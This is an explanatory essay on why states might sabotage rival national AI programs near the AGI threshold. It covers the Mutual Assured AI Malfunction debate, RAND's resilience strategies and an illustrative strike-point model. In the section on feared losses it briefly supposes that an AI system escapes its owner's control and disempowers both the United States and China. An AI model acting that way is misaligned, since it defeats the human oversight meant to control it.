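# Reassurance Against Preventive Sabotage of National AI Programs Near the AGI Threshold

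## Why a state might attack a rival's AI program

In a preventive attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) program, one state tries to stop or delay a rival's development of advanced AI. Strategists discuss such attacks mostly with the United States and China in mind. Some expect the first state with a sufficiently capable system to gain a large and lasting advantage over all others. A government that agrees, and believes it is losing, has a motive to wreck the rival's program while it still can. It may also overestimate the rival's progress and attack a program that is years from producing anything dangerous. A state with such a program would therefore like its rivals to know how far it has to go. But much of the evidence that would convince them, such as where its computers are and what runs on them, would also help an attacker.

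### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does a broad range of important tasks as well as or better than people, though definitions vary. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, require only that a system match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Karl Mueller, in an essay on averting attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), also requires that the system be able to improve itself without human help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who want states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The threshold is the level of AI capability or activity at which a rival would judge a program an intolerable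 danger. It may lie at AGI, below it or well above it, depending on what the rival fears.

A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, and preemptively to strike first when it believes an attack is imminent. Mueller notes that the difference matters legally, since a preemptive war may be lawful but a merely preventive one usually is not.

Sabotage is any deliberate disabling or degrading of a rival's AI project, from covert interference to a missile strike. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip foundries, data centers, the power supply, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. Besides missiles, an attacker could use cyberattacks, assassination, coercive threats or information warfare. The victim's response depends a good deal on how outrageous the act was and how clearly the victim can trace it to the attacker.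 A missile strike on a data center is easy to attribute, but the victim may mistake repeated training failures caused by software tampering for bad luck.

A state deciding whether to attack a rival's AI program can make two mistakes. It can attack a program that was nowhere near the AGI threshold (a false positive), or leave alone a program that then crosses the threshold (a false negative). The rival can try to prevent a false positive by offering reassurance, which is evidence or commitments that lower the state's fear enough for it to prefer not attacking. But the state also worries about a false negative, so it will not simply take the rival's word.

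### Why the two sides may fail to strike a bargain

War is costly for both sides, so two governments that foresee roughly how a war would end ought to be able to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treated their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war. He showed that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to a fight. An explanation of war between rational governments must therefore show what kept them from reaching such a settlement, not just why fighting looked attractive.

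Fearon found two convincing explanations. One is private information: a government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival does not, and it has an incentive to misrepresent them in order to get a better deal. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer is out of reach because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later, and no authority stands above states to enforce their contracts. (He allowed that some issues may be impossible to divide, but thought this less compelling, since states can usually add side-payments or link one issue to another.)

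Fearon attributes preventive war to a commitment problem. Earlier writers had argued that a declining power may reasonably fight now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon objected that this ignores the rising state, which does not want to fight while it is weak. It should therefore offer enough concessions, now and in the future, to make its rival prefer peace, but it cannot commit itself to making the future concessions.

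Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, of which 20 is available this year and 80 in later years. If they fought now, the declining state would win everything with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The declining state can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and the rising state 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so both would do better with any division that gives the declining state between 50 and 70. By next year, the rising state will be so strong that the declining state's probability of winning will be only 0.05. Fighting over the remaining 80 would then be worth 0.05 × 80 − 10 = −6 to the declining state, so it would not fight, and the rising state could keep all 80 whatever it had promised. The rising state can therefore guarantee its rival at most this year's 20. Since that is less than the 50 the declining state can expect from fighting now, it attacks, even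 though both states would have preferred a division in the 50 to 70 range.

Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in preventive war, in preemptive attacks driven by the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. A leading AI program seems to belong in this last category. It would be hard to concede because a state that gave up part of it to appease a rival would enter the next negotiation weaker. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence and concludes that private information and, especially, the commitment problem create a significant risk of war before one state achieves it.

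Reassurance can do more to reduce the problem of private information than the problem of commitment. A state could, at least in principle, disclose how capable its best AI system is and how soon it expects a better one, but even full disclosure would not establish what it will do once it is stronger. Evidence that the state is far from the AGI threshold can still postpone the commitment problem. If the shift in power is years away, the rival loses little by waiting and may use the time to catch up or negotiate.

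### What raises the pressure to attack

Fearon's theory explains how preventive war is possible, but not how likely it is in a given case. Burdette and Demelash took up that question for AGI at RAND, an American policy research organization. RAND later published their paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes at some length, has four variables:

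- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies
- the costs of those strategies
- how inevitable conflict with the rival appears, whether as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash judge an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come fast and the first mover's lead to last. Clark explains that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up, which reduces the pressure to attack.

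The effectiveness of an attack depends on how AGI is developed. If AGI requires very large concentrations of computing power, a few data centers may be indispensable, and destroying them may set a rival back considerably. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers. The gravest risk of an attack is escalation to a general war, which could bring about the ruin the attacker wanted to avoid. The decision also depends on whether leaders see conflict as inevitable, since a government has little reason to fear a stronger neighbor that it expects to leave it in peace. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they thought that AGI would leave them at the mercy of an enemy bent on their destruction, and that they could stop it by force without a general war.

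All of these conditions would have to hold together, and Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find preventive war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. Mueller, too, counts preserving a monopoly among the possible motives. A state that already had AGI might well have better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation, and it would know from experience what its rival was about to gain, although the attacker is usually pictured as a state that has fallen behind. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion rests on theory and three scenarios, since there is no record of AGI races, and their estimate of "low" is not numerical. It also applies only to war, and a government that would never order an air strike might still approve covert sabotage, which is less risky for the attacker.

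Leaders' beliefs matter so much in the framework because nobody has yet observed the shift it describes, so its size, speed and permanence are all expectations. Mueller argues that the actual rate of progress toward AGI, and its actual consequences, matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about them. A government might attack over a capability that its rival could never have built. Expectations could also make an attack less likely. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then follow quickly, in which case they would want to spy on American laboratories and would have no reason to disable them. Sarah Kreps, in another essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sees the main danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. Clark points out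 that advisers who explain to leaders how powerful AI may become give them a stronger reason to attack, but keeping leaders ignorant is not a sound policy either.

### A model of the decision

A small model helps to keep these considerations apart. Let p be the probability, in the eyes of the fearful state, that its rival is about to cross the threshold. Let q be the probability that an attack would stop it, L the loss that the fearful state would suffer if the rival crossed, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war. If the state waits, its expected loss is p × L. If it attacks, it pays C for certain and still suffers L whenever the danger was real and the attack failed, so that its expected loss is C + p × (1 − q) × L. Attacking is the better choice when

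p × q × L > C.

Dividing both sides by q × L gives the strike point, p = C / (q × L), the probability of a dangerous rival program above which attacking looks better than waiting. With L = 100, C = 20 and q = 0.5, the strike point is 20 / 50 = 0.4. If the state fears a loss ten times as great, L = 1,000, the strike point falls to 0.04. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative rather than measured, and only their ratios matter.

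| Case | L | C | q | Strike point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Much greater feared loss | 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| More resilient target | 100 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Heavier retaliation | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Greater feared loss, more resilient target | 1,000 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Greater feared loss, cheap sabotage that rarely works | 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

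The model is crude because it assumes a government is a single rational decision-maker and includes only two options, attacking now or never attacking. A state that can reconsider next month has another reason to wait, as long as it would not then be too late to attack. The model still shows which part of the decision each policy would affect.

Transparency acts on p. A state that can show that its program is far from the threshold lowers its rival's estimate below the strike point without moving that point. Resilience lowers q, the chance that an attack succeeds, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) makes it a central part of its advice to the United States. The threat of retaliation raises C, as do rewards for restraint, such as shared technology, that an attacker would forfeit. Mueller groups the options similarly: a state can protect its program, threaten to respond,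 or reassure and reward its rival. He also warns that defenses alone will not deter an attack when C is close to zero, because even a tiny chance of success may be reason enough to try. The last row of the table supports this warning.

L depends on what AGI would do for its owner. Mueller lists the powers that enthusiasts expect of it: irresistible military and cyber offense, invulnerable defenses, explosive growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's politics. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) adds that China could suffer a loss even if the system's owner were not hostile. If the United States failed to control its own system, the system might disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American dominance. Doubts about AGI's military value lower L. Fearon, for example, does not expect AGI to free any state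 from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

L matters so much because it sets the standard of proof. If a government's estimates are accurate and it attacks as soon as p passes the strike point, then at a strike point of 0.4, about 60 of every 100 programs it attacks would not have been about to cross. At 0.04, the figure is about 96. A government that fears a catastrophe will thus accept that most of its attacks will be false positives, even if it is rational and well informed. A lower strike point also means that its rival needs stronger evidence to reassure it. If the fearful state begins at p = 0.5, Bayes' rule implies that its rival can lower p to 0.4 with evidence that is one and a half times as likely to come from a harmless program as from a dangerous one. Lowering p to 0.04 requires evidence that is 24 times as likely to come from a harmless program.

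Evidence of that quality is likely to be detailed, and the details can change q as well as p. Using the starting values again, suppose a state's disclosures lower its rival's estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.3 but also reveal which buildings matter, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9. The product p × q × L then rises from 25 to 27, still above the cost of 20, and the strike point falls from 0.4 to about 0.22. The rival therefore has slightly more reason to attack the program, even though it now thinks the program is less dangerous.

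## The case for threatening sabotage while inviting inspection

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear of sabotage could persuade a government to admit inspectors to its AI program, even though the same fear gives it a reason to keep the program secret. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect its victim to destroy it in return.

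### Why its authors think the threat already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default situation, one that arises without a treaty, because governments have both the motive and the means for sabotage. The motive is the fear described above, that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. They make the argument to a general audience in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they write that rivals might threaten sabotage rather than cede power and ask how the United States might respond if Beijing overtook the American laboratories.

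*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states have the means to sabotage a rival's AI projects. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Governments also need little persuading to prepare, because their intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and plan how to disrupt it.

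It is less clear whether this is a reliable prediction. Oscar Delaney, who reviewed the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), broke it into three steps. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, it must then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these steps probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which makes the probability of all three about 25 percent. His figures also imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show that someone can take the threat of sabotage seriously and still doubt that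 it would produce a stable standoff.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not advocate attacks. They recommend measures to keep the standoff orderly, and the main one is a known escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe responses. It runs from espionage and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and finally to wider hostilities that threaten other assets. A state that starts at the bottom gives its rival a chance to back down, and it may find that the milder measures are enough. Other recommendations are that states

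- discuss which AI projects they would find intolerable
- build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation
- develop ways to observe and verify one another's work.

Hendrycks and Khoja want this arrangement to hold for some years, until states can move to a regime that relies more on verification. They do not expect it to last as long as nuclear deterrence has.

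### How a threat could lead to inspection

Hendrycks and colleagues link the threat to inspection in a short passage on how to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use. A state that relies on spies may see only a large data center full of advanced chips, without knowing whether it is training a dangerous system or answering consumers' questions. They reason that threatening an attack gives the state leverage to demand inspection, so it need not decide whether to attack based on espionage alone. The rival agrees because it would rather show inspectors an ordinary data center than lose it. Inspection then makes everyday AI services safer from attack and the threatening state less likely to start a conflict over a harmless target.

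Inspection would have to prevent mistakes like the one Jason Ross Arnold describes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Inspectors could in principle correct the error, but Arnold doubts that either government would distinguish the two cases accurately and in time.

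Suppose a state believes that its rival is running a dangerous project in one of five data centers, but does not know which. To be sure of hitting the project, it must attack all five, including four that provide ordinary services. If the rival opens four of them to inspectors, who find nothing, the state can leave those four alone, but it also learns which one to attack. A rival with no dangerous project can open all five, and it gains the most from the arrangement. A rival that opens none invites suspicion, although it may simply be protecting trade secrets or military work unrelated to superintelligence.

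David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the argument for leverage is circular. The essay is part of a series by individual authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. A threat to attack any program that crosses a certain line carries weight only if the threatening state can detect the crossing, but to detect it, the state needs the inspection it hopes to obtain by making the threat. Abecassis thinks a state could escape this circle only by threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, and he expects governments to resist this as blackmail.

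Hendrycks and Khoja picture deterrence developing gradually, from espionage and sabotage that each state can carry out alone to international verification. They argue that states will not rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. This avoids the circle if espionage is good enough to make the first threats believable. If it is not, a state could threaten to sabotage any program whose owner refuses inspection, since refusal is easy to observe. But it would then risk attacking harmless programs whose owners had refused for other reasons, which are the false positives that inspection is supposed to prevent.

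### Prevention instead of retaliation

Under MAD, a state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterward, while under MAIM it acts before its rival has the capability it fears. Deterrence theorists would say that MAD works by punishment, because the attacker would suffer for attacking, and that MAIM works mainly by denial, because the rival expects its project to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They call such action preemption because they consider a rival with sole control of superintelligence an imminent threat. By Mueller's distinction it is prevention, since the rival is not about to attack.

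The difference matters because much of the early criticism took the nuclear analogy literally. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear line, a way to see when a state has crossed it, reliable attribution of attacks, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still respond after being attacked, whether its response would succeed, and whether states can keep control of AI as they have kept control of nuclear weapons.

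Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A racer that expects anonymous sabotage still expects to fail, so attribution is unnecessary. MAIM also does not depend on a force that can survive a first strike, because the threatening state is not waiting to be hit. As for clear lines, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. (They do name one line, fully autonomous AI research, and concede that a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would be useless.)

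Their reply deals well with attribution and the survival of a retaliatory force, but less well with visibility. Prevention needs better information than retaliation, because a state that retaliates after a nuclear attack has little doubt that one took place, while a state that acts preventively must judge a danger that has not yet materialized. Mazarr's early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* goes further and argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. In his view, the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would make readiness to strike first a normal part of the relationship.

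Wildeford and Delaney also object, independently of the analogy, that the victim can threaten to hit back. They cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A Chinese leader considering a cyberattack on an American data center would have to weigh that possibility, and a missile strike would be riskier still. This is much the same policy that Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that ambiguity deters. If it deters attacks on American power grids, it may also deter attacks on American AI.

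A related objection is that governments now treat AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once officials grasp what is at stake, and they point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but until the norms change, the cost of attacking (C in the model above) remains high, which makes the threat less credible. The victim's government would also have to accept the new norm, and it has the least reason to do so.

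### Whether sabotage could stop a determined rival

MAIM's threat is credible only if sabotage would work. Shortly after the MAIM paper appeared, three RAND researchers argued in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), that the basic threat was not believable. As Mazarr later restated the point, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

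Hendrycks and Khoja answer by describing how exposed current projects are. The two sides seem to have different tasks in mind. An attacker trying to destroy a country's whole capacity to develop AI might well face hundreds of targets. To interrupt one very large project, it might need only to disable a few data centers or interfere with the work inside them. Interrupting one project is more feasible, but the country would keep its other data centers, its researchers and much of what they had learned, and could start again.

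For this reason Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a rival's program without stopping it. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if they discover interference. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. He also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players often had the United States and China covertly sabotage each other's programs. Both programs slowed but continued, and he had not yet seen a game in which even physical strikes halted AI development. Such games reflect the assumptions of their designers and players, and Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is small.

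If sabotage only delays a program, the threat of it may not deter a determined racer. Suppose a state values success in the race at 1,000 and must spend 100 to compete, and that sabotage would stop it with probability 0.5. Racing is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 to the state, and halting is worth nothing, so it races. The threat of sabotage alone would deter it only if the probability of sabotage stopping it exceeded 0.9. Otherwise, the threatening state would have to add a punishment whose expected harm to the racer exceeded 400. Abecassis similarly concludes that a sufficiently potent threat would probably have to extend to assets outside AI, and that this is much more likely to escalate.

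Rehman and colleagues make the related argument that a state that continues its program and is attacked loses no more than if it had halted the program to avoid the attack. Halting is even less attractive if the state expects its rival to keep developing AI. A threat from a state that is itself racing would therefore do little to persuade its rival to halt, and Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American AI while pressing ahead with its own. But he thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also be willing to limit its own development in exchange for an American slowdown.

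Abecassis acknowledges that leaders are often averse to risk, and that a high probability of losing an enormous investment might deter them even when average returns favored the race. He doubts that risk aversion is enough, since leaders who fear subjugation may take risks they would normally avoid.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. If its rivals made their most severe threats against fully autonomous AI research, the state would have a reason to choose less dangerous methods. It would also have to spend money and time protecting its program, leaving less for research. If it ignored milder sabotage, refused to negotiate and hardened its data centers, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile and would have more justification for considering stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that, in practice, a state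 would race regardless of the consequences if it foresaw such a response.

Some of this is persuasive, particularly the point about steering a racer toward safer methods, which requires only that one path look riskier than another. But the claim that threats help by slowing the race is weaker than the claim that they produce a stable peace. The effect on resources may also be temporary, because a racer that has protected its program is harder to sabotage afterward. In the model, this protection raises the rival's strike point, which makes the rival's threat less believable when the rival most needs it.

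### What a declared threat adds to the danger of the race

The most serious objection to MAIM is that it would cause the mistaken attacks it is meant to prevent. Rehman and colleagues expected each side to watch the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", because neither could tell when the critical moment had come, and feared that this would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how such a balance might collapse if each government expects to be attacked once its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and concludes that it should attack first.

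Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but attribute them to the race. Even if two rivals had never announced a policy on sabotage, each would fear what the other might do with superintelligence, and neither could see clearly how far the other had come. Both would have spies and cyber units, and a sudden breakthrough could alarm either one. Each would have a strike point, even if no one had calculated it, so one might attack without warning over an activity that the other had thought harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja are right in this respect, and a declared policy could even help, because a state that knows what would provoke an attack can avoid doing it.

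The spiral that Arnold describes may also be weaker than it looks. A nuclear first strike can destroy some of the weapons that the enemy would otherwise use, but an attack on a rival's data centers does not normally destroy its missiles or cyber units, so it offers little protection against sabotage in return. A reader defending MAIM made this point in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay. Superintelligence is the exception. Mazarr argues that a state that obtained it before its rivals attacked could block their attacks from then on. This gives a state close to success a reason to hurry, and its rivals a reason not to wait for better evidence.

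A public threat, however, creates dangers that silence would not. One is that a government loses credibility if it promises to act and then appears to tolerate a forbidden project. Suppose this loss is worth 5 in the model. Waiting becomes less attractive, and the strike point falls from 20 / 50 = 0.4 to (20 − 5) / 50 = 0.3. A government that put the probability of a dangerous program at 0.35 would have held back if it had said nothing. After making the threat, it would attack unless the threat or the inspections that followed brought its estimate below 0.3. A vaguer threat reduces the loss of credibility, since it is harder to show that the government has broken its word, but it also gives the rival less information about what to avoid.

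The threat also makes defensive measures weaker evidence that a program is dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening, together with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent. But a harmless program that has been threatened has a good reason to harden too. Suppose a government initially puts the probability that a program is dangerous at 0.2, and that 90 percent of dangerous programs would harden their data centers, but only 30 percent of harmless ones would do so without a threat. If the government sees hardening, its estimate should rise to about 0.43. If a public threat leads 80 percent of harmless programs to harden, the estimate should rise only to about 0.22. A government that ignored the effect of its own threat would still arrive at 0.43, which is above the strike point in either version of the model, and might attack a harmless program that had hardened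 only because it was threatened.

Early sabotage also may not work as a warning if it is anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail to establish what each side finds unacceptable, a state can use early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. They also say that sabotage need not be attributable. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but it conveys a message only if the victim recognizes it as sabotage and can work out who did it and why. A developer that mistakes sabotage for bad luck will carry on, and the saboteur will conclude that its rival has ignored a warning and escalate. To avoid this misunderstanding, the saboteur would have to identify itself and lose the protection from retaliation that secrecy gave it.

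## The case for renouncing attack and building resilience

MAIM's critics at RAND have proposed ways to prevent attacks on AI programs without threatening such attacks. Under their proposals, a state would protect its program so that an attack would achieve little, and would give its rival less reason to fear what the program may produce. The state could still threaten to retaliate against an attacker, but it would not strike first.

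### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the available measures into three approaches: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

To protect its program, a government can intercept attacks, conceal or disguise likely targets, harden them, or spread the work over enough sites that losing one is not crippling. These measures are in place whatever the rival does, so no one has to believe a promise for them to work. But the state has to spend money on them in advance and often accept slower AI research, and an attacker can look for the weak points that remain. Mueller also counts preemption, meaning attacks on the forces a rival might use, among these measures, but a strategy that renounces attack has to exclude it. He warns that such attacks between the United States and China could set off a major war.

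Threatening retaliation may be cheaper, since the United States already maintains armed forces meant to deter China. The threat would have to cover more than the attacker's AI industry, because a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own program to destroy the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. The victim must also know whom to punish. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games in which China exploited American discontent over AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, acting as government policymakers, struggled to determine who was responsible in time to respond. Real agencies might do better or worse, but a rival that expects such confusion has less reason to fear punishment.

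Reassurance and rewards give a rival more reason not to attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because its leaders were desperate to avoid the alternative. To keep a rival from reaching that point, a leading state could share technology, develop some AI jointly or let others see parts of its program. Mueller is cautious about how much this would achieve, because reputations change slowly and foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well.

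A state can combine these approaches only up to a point. It cannot protect its program as fully as possible and also leave it exposed to reassure a rival. Openness and shared technology may reduce suspicion but also improve the rival's ability to attack, and building forces that could punish an attacker may look like preparing for war. Mueller therefore favors measures that serve one purpose without undermining the others, such as the ability to trace covert attacks, most forms of resilience, and reassurance that does not depend on physical vulnerability.

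### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr combines several of these measures in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He starts from the premise that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and reach some fields well before others. Even a brilliant AI system would need time to turn its ideas into power, because people have to validate discoveries and build factories. If so, no single advance would give one state complete dominance, and its rivals would face no single moment when they had to attack or submit.

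Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers instead, such as engineered pathogens, AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that cause harm outside human control. Few of the deliberate attacks might come from a rival great power, so destroying its data centers would do little to prevent them. His strategy has four elements:

- The United States and China formally pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress.
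- Each improves its intelligence on AI programs and on the sources of attacks and accidents.
- Each continues to invest in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- Each makes its AI industry and its wider society more resilient.

Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for pledges to solve the problem alone, but sees them as a base for further cooperation, for example against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) cites a modest precedent, the November 2024 agreement between U.S. and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds some support for cooperation in game theory. When risks such as misuse and misalignment are added to its model of the race, there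 may be conditions in which the players cooperate to limit proliferation.

In the decision model, a pledge of restraint has the opposite effect to a public threat, because the government loses credibility by attacking rather than by waiting. If that loss is again worth 5, the total loss from attacking rises from 20 to 25, and the strike point rises from 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.3. The size of the credibility loss depends on whether anyone believed the pledge.

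Better intelligence makes the estimate of p more accurate, which helps protect a harmless program. Investment reduces L, since a state that keeps up has less to lose when its rival advances. Making the AI industry more resilient lowers q for a potential attacker, and making the rest of society more resilient lowers the state's own L. Mazarr's list for society includes better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training people to work when their systems are degraded. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) likewise makes resilience the central goal of AI policy and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

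Some of these elements conflict. Mazarr wants each state to know as much as possible about the other's AI program, but his resilience measures include concealing parts of the AI infrastructure, which would leave both states knowing less if both did it well. Investment poses a similar problem, because a state that spends heavily to avoid falling behind may look to its rival as if it is trying to pull ahead. The pledges and transparency Mazarr proposes would have to offset both effects.

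### AGI Rideout

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses more on how well the United States could cope with surprises than on what states promise. It does not offer a plan for winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. In RAND's 2026 podcast interview *AGI Rideout*, Mueller compares the transition to shooting rapids, where surviving the course is a large part of the contest. The government can steer a little but cannot set the river's speed or see far ahead, and Frelinger adds that nobody has mapped this stretch.

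The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which a force that can survive an attack does not have to respond at once. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack might disarm it. By the late 1960s, both had arsenals that were much more likely to survive, and their leaders could wait in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller hope for a similar change in the competition over AI.

Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, which lowers q for China. They also recommend that it develop the means to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, which lowers L for the United States and so reduces its own temptation to attack a Chinese program. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the paper, says that Frelinger and Mueller want a new intelligence center to watch for destabilizing military uses of AI. The reviewer sees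 a contradiction, because the two also doubt that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI. But watching for weapons requires less accuracy than judging how close a rival is to AGI. A government that prepares for a weapon that never appears wastes money, while one that attacks because it misjudged a rival's progress may start a war.

Frelinger calls time an asset, and a small extension of the decision model shows why. Suppose L = 100, C = 20, q = 0.5 and p = 0.5. Attacking now has an expected loss of 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, compared with 50 for never attacking, so the fearful state attacks if those are its only choices. If it could instead wait a month, learn for certain whether the program was dangerous, and still attack with the same chance of success, it would attack only if the program was dangerous. Its expected loss would then be 0.5 × (20 + 0.5 × 100) = 35, which makes waiting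 the best choice.

### Whether AGI would leave a rival defenseless

Both strategies are easier to defend if a country that is behind in AI does not expect to lose everything. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that a laggard with nuclear weapons would not. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and he doubts that AGI would change this. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even a country that had grown much richer through AGI would find it extremely dangerous to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

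The country could escape this danger only with a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time, without a realistic rehearsal. Suppose there are 200 such targets and AGI raises the chance of destroying each one to 99 percent. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one target survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The rival could also add decoys.

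Cyberattacks are harder to rule out with this arithmetic, because one flaw might let an attacker disable many weapons at once. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and he thinks an attack on command systems alone would have only temporary effects. He also doubts that a defense could be perfect, because missiles can change course unpredictably and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could try to smuggle nuclear devices into the enemy's country.

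Fearon accepts that AGI could do harm. States might respond with an expensive and dangerous nuclear arms race, and fear of a first strike could make a crisis worse. AGI might also help a state seize less vital territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. His argument therefore gives a laggard less reason to fear conquest, but it does not address the harm the laggard might suffer if the leader failed to control its system.

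In the model, the laggard's own nuclear weapons lower L, while the leader's raise C by making an attack more dangerous. Both effects depend on what the laggard's government believes. The volume's editors apply Mueller's point about beliefs to Fearon's argument. They argue that a disarming first strike may be technically unrealistic, but a government that fears a rival is about to achieve one could still attack. The illustrative figures below show how much depends on L.

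| The laggard's situation | L | C | q | Strike point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It expects subjugation | 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| It trusts its nuclear deterrent | 200 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
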